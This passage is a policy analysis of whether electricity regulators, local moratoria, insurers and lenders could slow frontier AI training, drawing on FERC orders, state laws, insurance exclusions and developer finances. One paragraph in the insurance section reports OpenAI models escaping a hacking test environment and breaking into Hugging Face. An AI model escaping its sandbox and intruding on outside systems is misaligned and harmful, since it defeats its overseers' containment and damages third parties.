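The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, and leaves retail sales to the states. A large data center buys power at retail but may connect directly to the interstate grid, so both FERC and the states can claim authority over it. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to speed up these connections and, according to White & Case, argued that FERC had jurisdiction over them.

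On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large electricity users or propose new ones within 60 days. It suggested defining a large load as a new customer with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, among other conditions. The orders changed no rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, and their stated purpose was to connect data centers faster.

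FERC also declined twice in 2026 to let PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, restrict data centers. PJM's independent market monitor had asked FERC to rule that PJM could connect large data centers only when it could serve them reliably. FERC unanimously refused (NYSRC, *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint*, 2026). On October 9 it rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail large users that hadn't brought matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC thought the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory.

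FERC does allow curtailment in exchange for a faster connection. In June it approved a service from the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, that connects data centers quickly but can cut their power when the grid is strained (Howland 2026, *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*). PJM returned in November with a proposal to review each new connection, along with new power plants, in a single one-year study (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Even this faster process would take twice the six-month period used here.

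State commissions have more direct power over data centers as customers. In March 2023 the utility AEP Ohio stopped signing new data-center agreements in central Ohio because it lacked transmission capacity. In July 2025 the state commission approved new terms that required large data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserved, even if they used less. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the abandoned requests were probably speculative, so construction fell by less.

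Texas has the clearest law on curtailment. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers customers that use at least 75 megawatts. Those that connect after 2025 must install equipment that lets the grid operator or utility disconnect them during an emergency that forces power cuts to ordinary customers. Before an emergency reaches that stage, ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, can order some large users to reduce their demand or switch to backup generators. A data center with enough generators could therefore comply with that order without stopping a training run.

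The Energy Department's emergency orders have mainly increased the power supply. In 2025 the department repeatedly ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open past its planned closure. During a winter storm in January 2026, it authorized ERCOT to call on data centers' backup generators. Section 202(c) lets the department order "temporary connections" and the generation or delivery of electricity, but doesn't clearly let it order a customer to stop using power.

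### Curtailing a one-gigawatt data center

If a grid operator cuts off a one-gigawatt data center for 100 hours a year, the data center loses 1.1 percent of its annual computing. If the cuts come as 25 four-hour interruptions, and engineers need another hour each time to restart the work from saved copies, the loss rises to 125 hours, or 1.4 percent. For a developer whose computing power triples every year, that loss equals about five days of growth, even if all its chips are at that site.

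The 100 cut-off hours could be more disruptive if they all fell during one important training run. A 60-day run would then take at least 64 days, unless the developer moved the work elsewhere. In the earlier example, six months without new chips led to a 42 percent shortfall in computing. Cutting this site's computing by the same percentage would require shutting it down for 10 hours every day.

Real curtailment would probably be milder than this. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that existing American grids could support 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up an average of 0.25 percent of their maximum yearly consumption. For a data center, that equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, but the cuts would usually be partial and spread over about 85 hours.

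A developer could also protect its largest training run by delaying less important experiments. In a May 2025 test in Phoenix, the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-chip cluster by 25 percent for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs. Another option is to run chips at lower power, which usually reduces their speed by a smaller percentage than their electricity use.

Curtailment would slow development much more if it lasted for weeks. But grid operators curtail customers to balance supply and demand, and they no longer have that reason once the shortage ends.

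### Local moratoria and the midterms

A data-center moratorium is a temporary halt on approving new data centers. American local governments adopted many in 2026, but counts vary widely because there is no central register.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| At least 76 | Local governments that had tried to adopt a moratorium or ban, according to the National League of Cities in August |
| More than 100 | Local governments with bans or restrictions, according to a law firm in August |
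| More than 300 | Local bans and moratoria since 2023, most of them from 2026, counted in June |
| 632 | Jurisdictions that had paused data centers, according to a company that tracks local meetings, in September |

These figures come, in order, from Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026), McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, Chang's *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (2026), and Adhikari's *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (2026). Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) found that most local moratoria were pauses while officials wrote development standards.

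The number of local data center moratoria is a poor measure of their effect. In October the research firm SemiAnalysis checked individual projects and found that only three, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be delayed. That is about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts it expected to come online in 2027. About 21 gigawatts of projects were in moratorium areas, but Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that the moratoria usually did not cover the project's site, permits or timeline. SemiAnalysis's audit left out a pause by Texas's environmental agency.

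Other estimates are much higher. The research firm Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, that were delayed or canceled in the first three months of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The blog Live in the Future cites a Bernstein estimate that opposition had stranded 38 gigawatts of planned capacity. Planned capacity includes projects that may never have found customers or funding, so SemiAnalysis's project-by-project check is better evidence of what developers will lose.

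Statewide moratoria could matter more than local ones, since a company can't avoid them by moving to the next county. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for data centers expected to draw more than 20 megawatts, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. In July New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. Maine's legislature had passed one earlier, but its governor vetoed it.

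The November 3 midterms gave opponents of data centers more power. Voters chose tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by the next day (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Democrats won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026) reported that 12 of the 34 winners in governors' races already called supported bans or moratoria. Investors soon worried that construction would slow.

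Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium four days after its mayor proposed it. It took effect immediately but stopped no projects, because the city had no applications for very large data centers. Memphis, home of SpaceXAI's Colossus, had adopted a 135-day pause in October after an 18-month version failed in a tied vote. Neither measure shut down a working data center.

Texas could have a larger effect because developers are building so much there. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) noted that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. She takes office in January 2027, the month the legislature meets. A new Texas law can't take effect until 90 days after the session ends, which would be late August, unless two-thirds of each house votes for an earlier date.

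A national moratorium looks less likely. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would ban building or upgrading data centers that draw 20 megawatts or more until Congress enacts AI safeguards. Democrats won both chambers in November, but *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found that only 16 percent of congressional winners supported a ban or moratorium at any level of government. Trump, who has championed data centers, could also veto the bill.

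### Singapore, Dublin and the Netherlands

Singapore stopped releasing state land for new data centers in 2019, when the industry's growing electricity use conflicted with the government's climate goals. It ended the halt in January 2022 and awarded 80 megawatts of new capacity to four bidders the following year. This first award was small compared with the more than 1,400 megawatts of data centers the country had by 2024.

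Much of the growth moved across the border to Johor, Malaysia, which had about 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021 and roughly 1,300 megawatts operating, under construction or planned by 2024. The halt therefore limited data centers far less in the region than in Singapore. Companies that already had approval could also keep building, as Facebook did with a data center it had announced in 2018.

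In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator told grid companies to consider whether a proposed data center was in an area short of power, and whether it could generate its own power and reduce its demand when asked. EirGrid, the national grid operator, then indicated that it wouldn't offer new connections around Dublin until about 2028. In December 2025, the regulator adopted a new policy that lets data centers connect if they provide enough generation or storage to match their demand.

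Electricity use by Irish data centers nevertheless grew 31 percent in 2022, 20 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024, partly because companies were still filling sites that already had connections. Data centers used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 14 percent in 2021. The limits may have helped slow this growth, but consumption was still rising three years after they began.

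In February 2022, the Dutch government announced a nine-month halt on very large data centers, which it later made permanent. The halt covered sites larger than 10 hectares with at least 70 megawatts of power, except in two northern areas. That year Meta abandoned a planned data center in Zeewolde, near Amsterdam. The Dutch Senate had urged the government, which owned part of the land, not to cooperate with the project yet. Meta had spent years planning the site but could still build in other countries.

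### Generating power on site

A data center that generates its own electricity can avoid waiting for a grid connection. It still needs fuel, equipment and air permits. Large gas turbines can take years to arrive, but companies can get smaller turbines, gas engines or fuel cells sooner.

Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, began training on its Colossus supercomputer in Memphis in July 2024. The local grid could supply only a small part of the power it needed, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 turbines at the site, and thermal images appeared to show 33 of them running. The county health department had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that didn't yet need a permit.

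On July 2, 2025, the department granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. By then the company had trained and released Grok 3, and it released Grok 4 a week later. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that turbines of this kind need permits even if their operators call them temporary. The dispute may have made xAI's later projects more expensive, but it didn't stop training in Memphis.

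For a second data center, xAI put turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where state officials let it use them temporarily without a full permit. The company could then keep its chips in Tennessee and get power from a state with more accommodating regulators. Large developers already have sites in several states, so a moratorium in one state would not stop them from building in another.

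On-site power weakens the grid operator's control but makes air regulators more important. A regulator that revoked a turbine permit could stop most of the computing at a site with little grid power. Revoking a permit would take longer than curtailing grid power, and the company could seek a court order to keep the turbines running in the meantime. FERC's recent rules for on-site generation in PJM, described by the National Law Review, limit how far some customers can use that generation to reduce their transmission charges, but they don't stop a data center from running its own generators.

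### Cutting power for the sake of AI safety

FERC probably couldn't hold back a data center on the grounds that frontier AI is dangerous. The Federal Power Act requires it to prevent unreasonable or unduly discriminatory rates and practices. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that FERC's predecessor couldn't use its duty to serve the "public interest" as a general power to promote public welfare. The Court interpreted the phrase according to the purposes of the energy laws, mainly plentiful supplies at reasonable prices.

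A rule that curtailed only data centers used for frontier training would be open to a discrimination claim if other customers put the same strain on the grid. FERC could treat customers differently because of their size or the way their demand changes, but it would need evidence about the grid. A court could reject a grid-based reason if officials had invented it to hide their real one.

The Energy Department's powers depend on an electricity emergency. If an AI system attacked the grid, the president could declare a "grid security emergency" under section 215A of the Federal Power Act. The Energy Secretary could then order emergency measures to protect the grid for up to 15 days at a time, perhaps including limits on certain users. A training run that posed no threat to the grid wouldn't qualify as an emergency.

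States have broader powers. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state's reason was economic, and Congress had reserved only radiation safety for federal regulation. Congress has not reserved AI safety in the same way, so a state law that halted data centers on AI safety grounds might survive unless Congress overrode it or a court found that it burdened interstate commerce too heavily.

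Cities and counties have only the authority their states give them. Hood County, Texas, dropped a proposed data center moratorium after a state senator wrote that the county had no power to adopt one and threatened legal action, according to Kiowa County Press' *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials*. Local officials face less legal risk when they cite noise, water or electricity demand, because zoning laws are meant to address those effects. They don't need to mention AI safety if these reasons are genuine.

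### Electricity and permits on the four tests

Grid operators can cut off connected data centers during a shortage, and many local governments can refuse to approve new ones. But no American electricity regulator clearly has the power to stop frontier training for safety reasons. A state legislature could probably create that power for data centers in its own state.

Grid operators can curtail data centers' power use within minutes, but they do so only when the grid needs it. City councils have adopted moratoria on data centers within days, while FERC is trying to connect data centers faster. None of these bodies has tried to stop a frontier training run.

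Developers can get around brief power cuts by using backup generators or moving work to other data centers. If they are refused a grid connection, they can generate power on site or build in another state. A statewide halt on new data centers in Texas would be harder to avoid than a local one, but companies could still use the data centers already running there.

The restrictions in Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands lasted for years, long enough to change where companies built. Curtailment usually lasts only hours. A grid operator could significantly slow frontier development within six months only by keeping large data centers offline for weeks, and existing electricity laws give it little basis to do so once the shortage has passed.

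## Insurers

Insurers can stop an activity by refusing to cover it if a law, a lender or a contract requires insurance, even though they can't cut a data center's power or revoke its permits. For example, nearly all major oil ports will turn away a tanker without liability insurance, even if it is seaworthy and fully crewed, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

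Insurers can slow frontier AI development only if someone with the power to stop a training run requires the developer to carry insurance against harm its models might do. No US federal or state law requires this insurance. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that for many American businesses, perhaps most, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That may be true of a hospital deciding whether to use a chatbot, but it applies much less to the companies that train frontier models.

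### What developers and data centers have to insure

| Policy | Who usually requires it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | Almost every US state | Injuries to employees |
| Construction and property insurance | Lenders and landlords | Damage to buildings and equipment |
| General liability | Landlords and business customers | Injuries to other people and damage to their property |
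| Cyber and professional liability | Business customers | Data breaches and faulty services |

These requirements rarely depend on what a developer trains. If an insurer excluded AI harms from a developer's general liability policy, the policy would still cover the sort of claim a landlord worries about, such as a visitor's fall.

Losing property insurance would be more serious, because it could put a data center's owner in breach of its loan. But lenders can usually buy a policy themselves and charge the borrower for it. Property insurers also have little reason to refuse coverage, since the risk of a fire doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

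Business customers could stop buying from a developer that lost its cyber or professional cover. That would reduce its revenue without directly stopping its training. Customers also have little bargaining power, because there are few frontier developers. CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms from these developers that they would refuse from other suppliers.

### Airlines, tankers and nuclear reactors

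In 2001, airlines' policies let insurers cancel cover for war, hijacking and terrorism on seven days' notice. Insurers gave that notice on September 17, six days after the September 11 attacks. They offered to replace the cover for harm to people and property on the ground, but only up to $50 million, when airlines had often carried $1 billion or more. With only that cover, many airlines would have had to stop flying, because the companies that leased or financed their aircraft required much higher limits.

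Governments stepped in before the week was over. Congress passed a law that let the Transportation Department pay airlines' extra premiums and take responsibility for terrorism claims above $100 million. Britain and other European countries offered their own guarantees. The US government kept selling war-risk insurance to airlines until 2014.

In 2012, governments used shipping's dependence on insurance to restrict Iran's oil exports. The European Union barred its insurers from covering tankers that carried Iranian oil. At the time, a group of mostly European insurers covered about nine-tenths of the world's tankers. Iran's oil exports fell by about 40 percent that year, though Europe's refusal to buy the oil and American sanctions on banks also contributed. Japan kept importing some of the oil by passing a law that guaranteed up to $7.6 billion of liability for each tanker bound for its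 ports.

During the war between the United States and Iran, insurers withdrew war-risk liability cover for the Strait of Hormuz on March 5, 2026. CSIS considers this a major reason that shipowners stayed away. The effect of the withdrawal is hard to isolate because Iran was also using missiles, drones and sea mines to close the strait.

The nuclear industry couldn't get enough private insurance to start. In the 1950s private insurers would cover an American reactor for up to $60 million, while a government study estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at the combined $560 million, or 8 percent of that estimate. Each operator of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of private cover and share the cost of any larger accident, up to a total of roughly $16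 billion. Congress has extended the law to 2065.

Insurers could withdraw within days in the airline and Hormuz cases because war-risk policies have short cancellation clauses. Ordinary liability and property policies usually run for a year, and state laws limit insurers' right to cancel them early. If renewals fall evenly through the year, an exclusion that every insurer adopted today would reach only half of these policies within six months.

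Governments have repeatedly replaced lost insurance cover for industries they valued. Britain created a terrorism insurance pool, Pool Re, in 1993 after bombings in London, and the United States set up a similar federal program in 2002. Governments that wanted to stop Iran's oil trade gave it no such protection. The Trump administration has opposed a slowdown in AI, so it would probably replace any cover that frontier developers lost, as governments did for airlines in 2001.

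### AI exclusions and the developers' own cover

Insurers wrote most current business policies without generative AI in mind, so the policies neither mention nor exclude it. Since late 2025, many insurers have sought to change this. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that the American insurer W.R. Berkley had proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose its cover just because the plaintiff alleged that AI was involved.

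The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts policy language for much of the American industry, issued standard exclusions for generative AI that took effect on January 1, 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, according to CSIS, and by April state regulators had approved over 80 percent of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries.

Approval doesn't oblige an insurer to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies were still silent on AI. Two months later, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) cited Erin Kenneally's view that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding coverage for it. Her company aims to sell insurers evidence for pricing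 AI risks, so she has a commercial interest in the problem. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies pay some AI claims and a specialist market is likely to develop.

A table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, makes AI cover look scarcer than it may be. It lists 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But a company needs only one policy to cover each risk. If every risk had exactly one policy that covered it in full, the table would still show 98 exclusions.

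The new exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI. A bank that loses its cover might buy less from a developer, which would eventually leave the developer with less money for chips. Insurers may also struggle to enforce the exclusions. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that it can be hard to prove whether AI contributed to a cyberattack.

Developers already operate with much less insurance than they might need. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, although Semafor noted that the figure was disputed. That amount would pay for about two days of OpenAI's planned computing in 2026, and is a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors in a copyright settlement.

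Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for that settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). In its IPO filing, the company also disclosed that it had promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit. It warned that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*) and that even the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

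Anthropic disclosed all this while planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, so a shortage of insurance hasn't stopped it. It can absorb large losses itself. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion, 87 times the copyright settlement.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and funds to insure itself. Google, Meta and Microsoft have used captives for some online risks since the 2010s. A captive can issue the proof of insurance that customers and landlords ask for, though some of them will accept only an insurer with a strong independent credit rating.

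In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most AI lawsuits concern released products or training data, but this harm came from internal testing. Insurers could respond by excluding such accidents from coverage or by demanding safer testing.

The best-documented change in insurance wording began before the break-in became public. On July 10, ISO's parent company, Verisk, confirmed that ISO was drafting exclusions for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later. The drafting was therefore probably not a response to the break-in, although CSIS presents it as evidence of how insurers reacted.

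The incident did draw attention to a gap in existing policies. A cyber policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover damage done by an AI agent. In a July report, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco insurance startup, estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents lay in policies that didn't mention them and weren't priced for the risk.

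### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer could refuse cover or offer it on conditions that make development safer and perhaps slower. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments have since written its model codes into law. Auto insurers fund crash tests that have shaped how manufacturers design cars. CSIS argues that insurers can set such standards faster than legislatures can.

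AIUC already offers up to $50 million of cover to companies whose AI agents meet its safety standard, with outside tests every quarter. An insurer could ask a frontier developer for similar tests before each large training run, and a failed test would delay the run. But this would work only if the developer wanted the policy enough to accept the delay.

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, concluded in 2025 that insurers had competed on price and breadth of coverage instead of making their customers more secure. Insurers enforced their security requirements inconsistently and may have helped finance more attacks by reimbursing ransom payments. CSIS accepts much of this criticism but thinks licensed inspection organizations could help insurers do better with AI. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed that idea,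 funded the CSIS paper.

Even a diligent insurer has reason to care about losses only up to the policy's limit. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but an insurer with a $50 million limit expects to pay only $50,000. It would have little reason to demand precautions that cost millions.

Insurers are reluctant to raise their limits because a fault in one model could harm thousands of customers at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million in a year. If the losses are independent, their insurer can expect about $100 million of claims in a typical year and set its premiums accordingly. If a single model failure causes them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average annual cost is the same, but the insurer could go bankrupt before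 it had collected enough premiums.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. A law that required this insurance before training would give insurers the lever they now lack. If the law required more cover than anyone would sell, it would effectively ban training by companies that couldn't insure themselves. But legislators who wanted the industry to continue could cap its liability or add public money, as Congress did for nuclear power. AIUC's report sketches an arrangement with about $500 million of private cover and an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions. That would help pay for an accident, but developers that could afford their share could keep training.

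### Insurance on the four tests

An insurer can lawfully decline to renew a developer's policies, but this gives it no power over training as long as nobody requires developers to carry that insurance. Insurers would take a legal risk if they jointly withheld property insurance to make a developer stop training. Their broad exemption from federal antitrust law doesn't cover boycotts, and in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court explained that refusing unrelated business to force a concession can count as a boycott.

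Insurers have shown that they will act quickly to protect themselves from losses, but none of their AI exclusions was meant to slow frontier development. Annual renewals would also delay a wider withdrawal of coverage.

The largest developers can get around an insurer's refusal to cover them by paying claims themselves or setting up captive insurers, which they own. Smaller companies would find this harder, but they aren't training frontier models.

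AI exclusions could last for years, as earlier exclusions for cyber losses did. The US government would be more likely to intervene if insurers' withdrawal threatened to stop frontier training. Competition with China would be another reason to intervene, since four Chinese agencies issued guidelines in March 2026 to expand insurance for AI and other priority technologies.

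## Investors and lenders

The largest developers need money for computing. Investors buy shares in developers, and lenders finance many of the data centers that developers rent. Investors and lenders could withhold money to slow a developer that couldn't pay its bills from sales or savings.

A bank's refusal to lend is a lever, but a fall in share prices isn't, even if it makes money scarce, because no single person or body decides on the fall or can target it at frontier training.

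### Which developers need new money

OpenAI expects its spending to exceed the money coming in by $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure is about 80 percent above the company's earlier forecast. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple from $35 billion to about $105 billion in 2027, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). It also has about $730 billion of computing contracts to pay for.

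Anthropic currently takes in more money than it spends. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) calculated a surplus of about $3.45 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its initial public offering. The offering in November raised another $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's weakness is its fixed costs. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts, 70 percent of which Anthropic can't cancel even if its sales disappoint.

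| Developer | Main sources of money | Needs new outside money within six months? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investors and sales | Probably not |
| Anthropic | Sales and its November IPO | No |
| Google DeepMind | Google's profits | No |
| Meta | Its own profits | No |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's sales and its June IPO | Probably not |

Even profitable parent companies use outside money to build faster. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that Google announced plans in June to raise $80 billion for AI. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion that month, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). If investors had refused, Google could still have paid for a smaller expansion out of its profits.

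Neoclouds are the companies that most need new money within months. These are smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. Data center developers have a similar need because they pay for a building long before a tenant pays rent. Refusing to fund either group would slow only the growth of computing capacity.

### How long OpenAI could last without investors

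The number of months a company can continue is its cash divided by its monthly cash burn. *OpenAI烧钱远超预期，1.25万亿估值的上市计划会推迟吗？* (产经前哨, 2026) puts OpenAI's cash at more than $100 billion at the end of September. If OpenAI burned $15 billion in the last quarter and raised no more money, it would start 2027 with more than $85 billion.

That cash figure comes from an AI-written market commentary, so it could be badly wrong. The last column of the table shows what would happen if OpenAI had half that much cash in September.

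| Revenue in 2027 | Cash burn in 2027 | Months that $85 billion would last | Months that $35 billion would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| $105 billion, as forecast | $40 billion | 25.5 | 10.5 |
| $52.5 billion, half the forecast | $92.5 billion | 11.0 | 4.5 |
| $35 billion, no growth | $110 billion | 9.3 | 3.8 |

OpenAI would run out of money within six months only if it had much less cash than reported and its sales also fell far short. Even then, it could keep training for longer by cutting other spending. The lower rows are based on OpenAI spending as planned, though it would need fewer chips to serve fewer customers.

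OpenAI needs investors in the longer run. In a July presentation described by Dina, the company forecast that it would burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, nearly three times the cash it reportedly holds.

Anthropic could last longer. Its expected computing bills for the coming year, including those from SpaceX at full delivery, come to about $83 billion. The $203 billion from its earlier cash and its IPO would cover those bills for 29 months without any sales, though it would also have to pay its staff.

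### Who could withhold money on purpose

Outside shareholders don't have enough votes to force a slowdown at most of these companies. Mowshowitz explains that a special share class lets Anthropic's founders largely run the company. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, Musk controls most at SpaceX, and Google's two founders together hold just over half the votes at its parent company. American shareholders can propose resolutions, but most only advise the board, and shareholders usually have to submit them about four months before the company sends out its annual meeting papers.

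A large investor can do more by attaching conditions to new money. In spring 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank led an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with the right to cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. An investor could demand a limit on training in the same way, but a developer with $100 billion in the bank could turn down the offer.

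Lenders write conditions called covenants into their loans. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can usually withhold further funds or demand early repayment. Covenants normally cover things like cash flow and construction deadlines, so a bank worried about frontier AI could add a limit on training only in a new loan. The borrower is also often a builder or chip owner with no control over what the AI developer trains.

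Lenders that seized AI chips after a default would probably not take them out of use. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that a company that bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, and that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. If the company defaulted, its lenders could turn to Broadcom for most of the money. If they took the chips, they would want to rent them out again quickly, because idle chips earn nothing and lose value every month.

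The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can delay a public offering by asking questions about the company's registration statement until it is satisfied. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a draft statement, and it priced its shares 170 days later, on November 18. PitchBook (2026) estimated that questions about Anthropic's governance could add 60 to 90 days to the SEC's review.

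The SEC has a clear power here, but it is meant to judge whether investors have the information they need, not whether the business is safe for the world. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SEC staff asked SpaceX on May 29 about leaving its Anthropic contracts out of its filing. SpaceX still went public in June. A delay also has little effect on a company with plenty of cash. Anthropic could have waited another 90 days without cutting its computing, and a private company can raise money from large investors without SEC review.

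### What the autumn 2026 sell-off cut

Lenders became cautious months before the sharpest falls in share prices. *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reported that worldwide issuance of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (董) reported that Société Générale and two large Japanese banks had become choosier about data-center loans. All four of the riskier data-center bonds issued since July had sold below face value, compared with three of the ten issued before that.

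One of the four came from CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner building a data center for Meta. It sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 7.875 percent interest and 98.5 cents on the dollar, a discount that cost it about $35 million. 董 reported that no major deal had been withdrawn at that point.

In mid-October CoreWeave's shares fell 23.6 percent in a week, and two companies that build AI data centers, SB Energy and Firmus Grid, postponed or shelved their IPOs. 정 (2026) also reported in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* that at least 47 large American data-center projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused approval in 2026. The causes included power shortages and permit problems as well as money, so the count doesn't show how many projects were held up by a lack of funding.

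The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent on November 5, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. The Nasdaq dropped again on December 4, but its close of 24,187, reported by Xinhua, was only 0.5 percent below its level after the November 5 fall.

Smaller borrowers reacted within days. By November 9, some neoclouds had shelved bond sales and banks were tightening terms even for projects with strong guarantors, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026).

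Anthropic, by contrast, priced its shares above the proposed range two weeks after the November 5 fall. They closed 17 percent above the IPO price on their first day, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The shares fell below the IPO price within a week, but by then Anthropic had already raised the money.

OpenAI found investors harder to persuade. It cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and lowered the valuation it sought from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that it had raised about $11 billion by early December. That was $19 billion short of the original target, a gap that would have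 covered almost six months of its forecast cash burn in 2027. OpenAI had ruled out a 2026 IPO by mid-September, when The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) appeared, so the November fall didn't cause that decision.

By early December, no frontier developer had announced that it was canceling a training run or chip order because of the sell-off. The closest case, described in Parekh's *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026), is Anthropic's decision not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older Nvidia H200 chips. Their computing power equals about 4 percent of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion, so it more likely gave up the chips because it wanted newer ones than because it couldn't afford to keep them.

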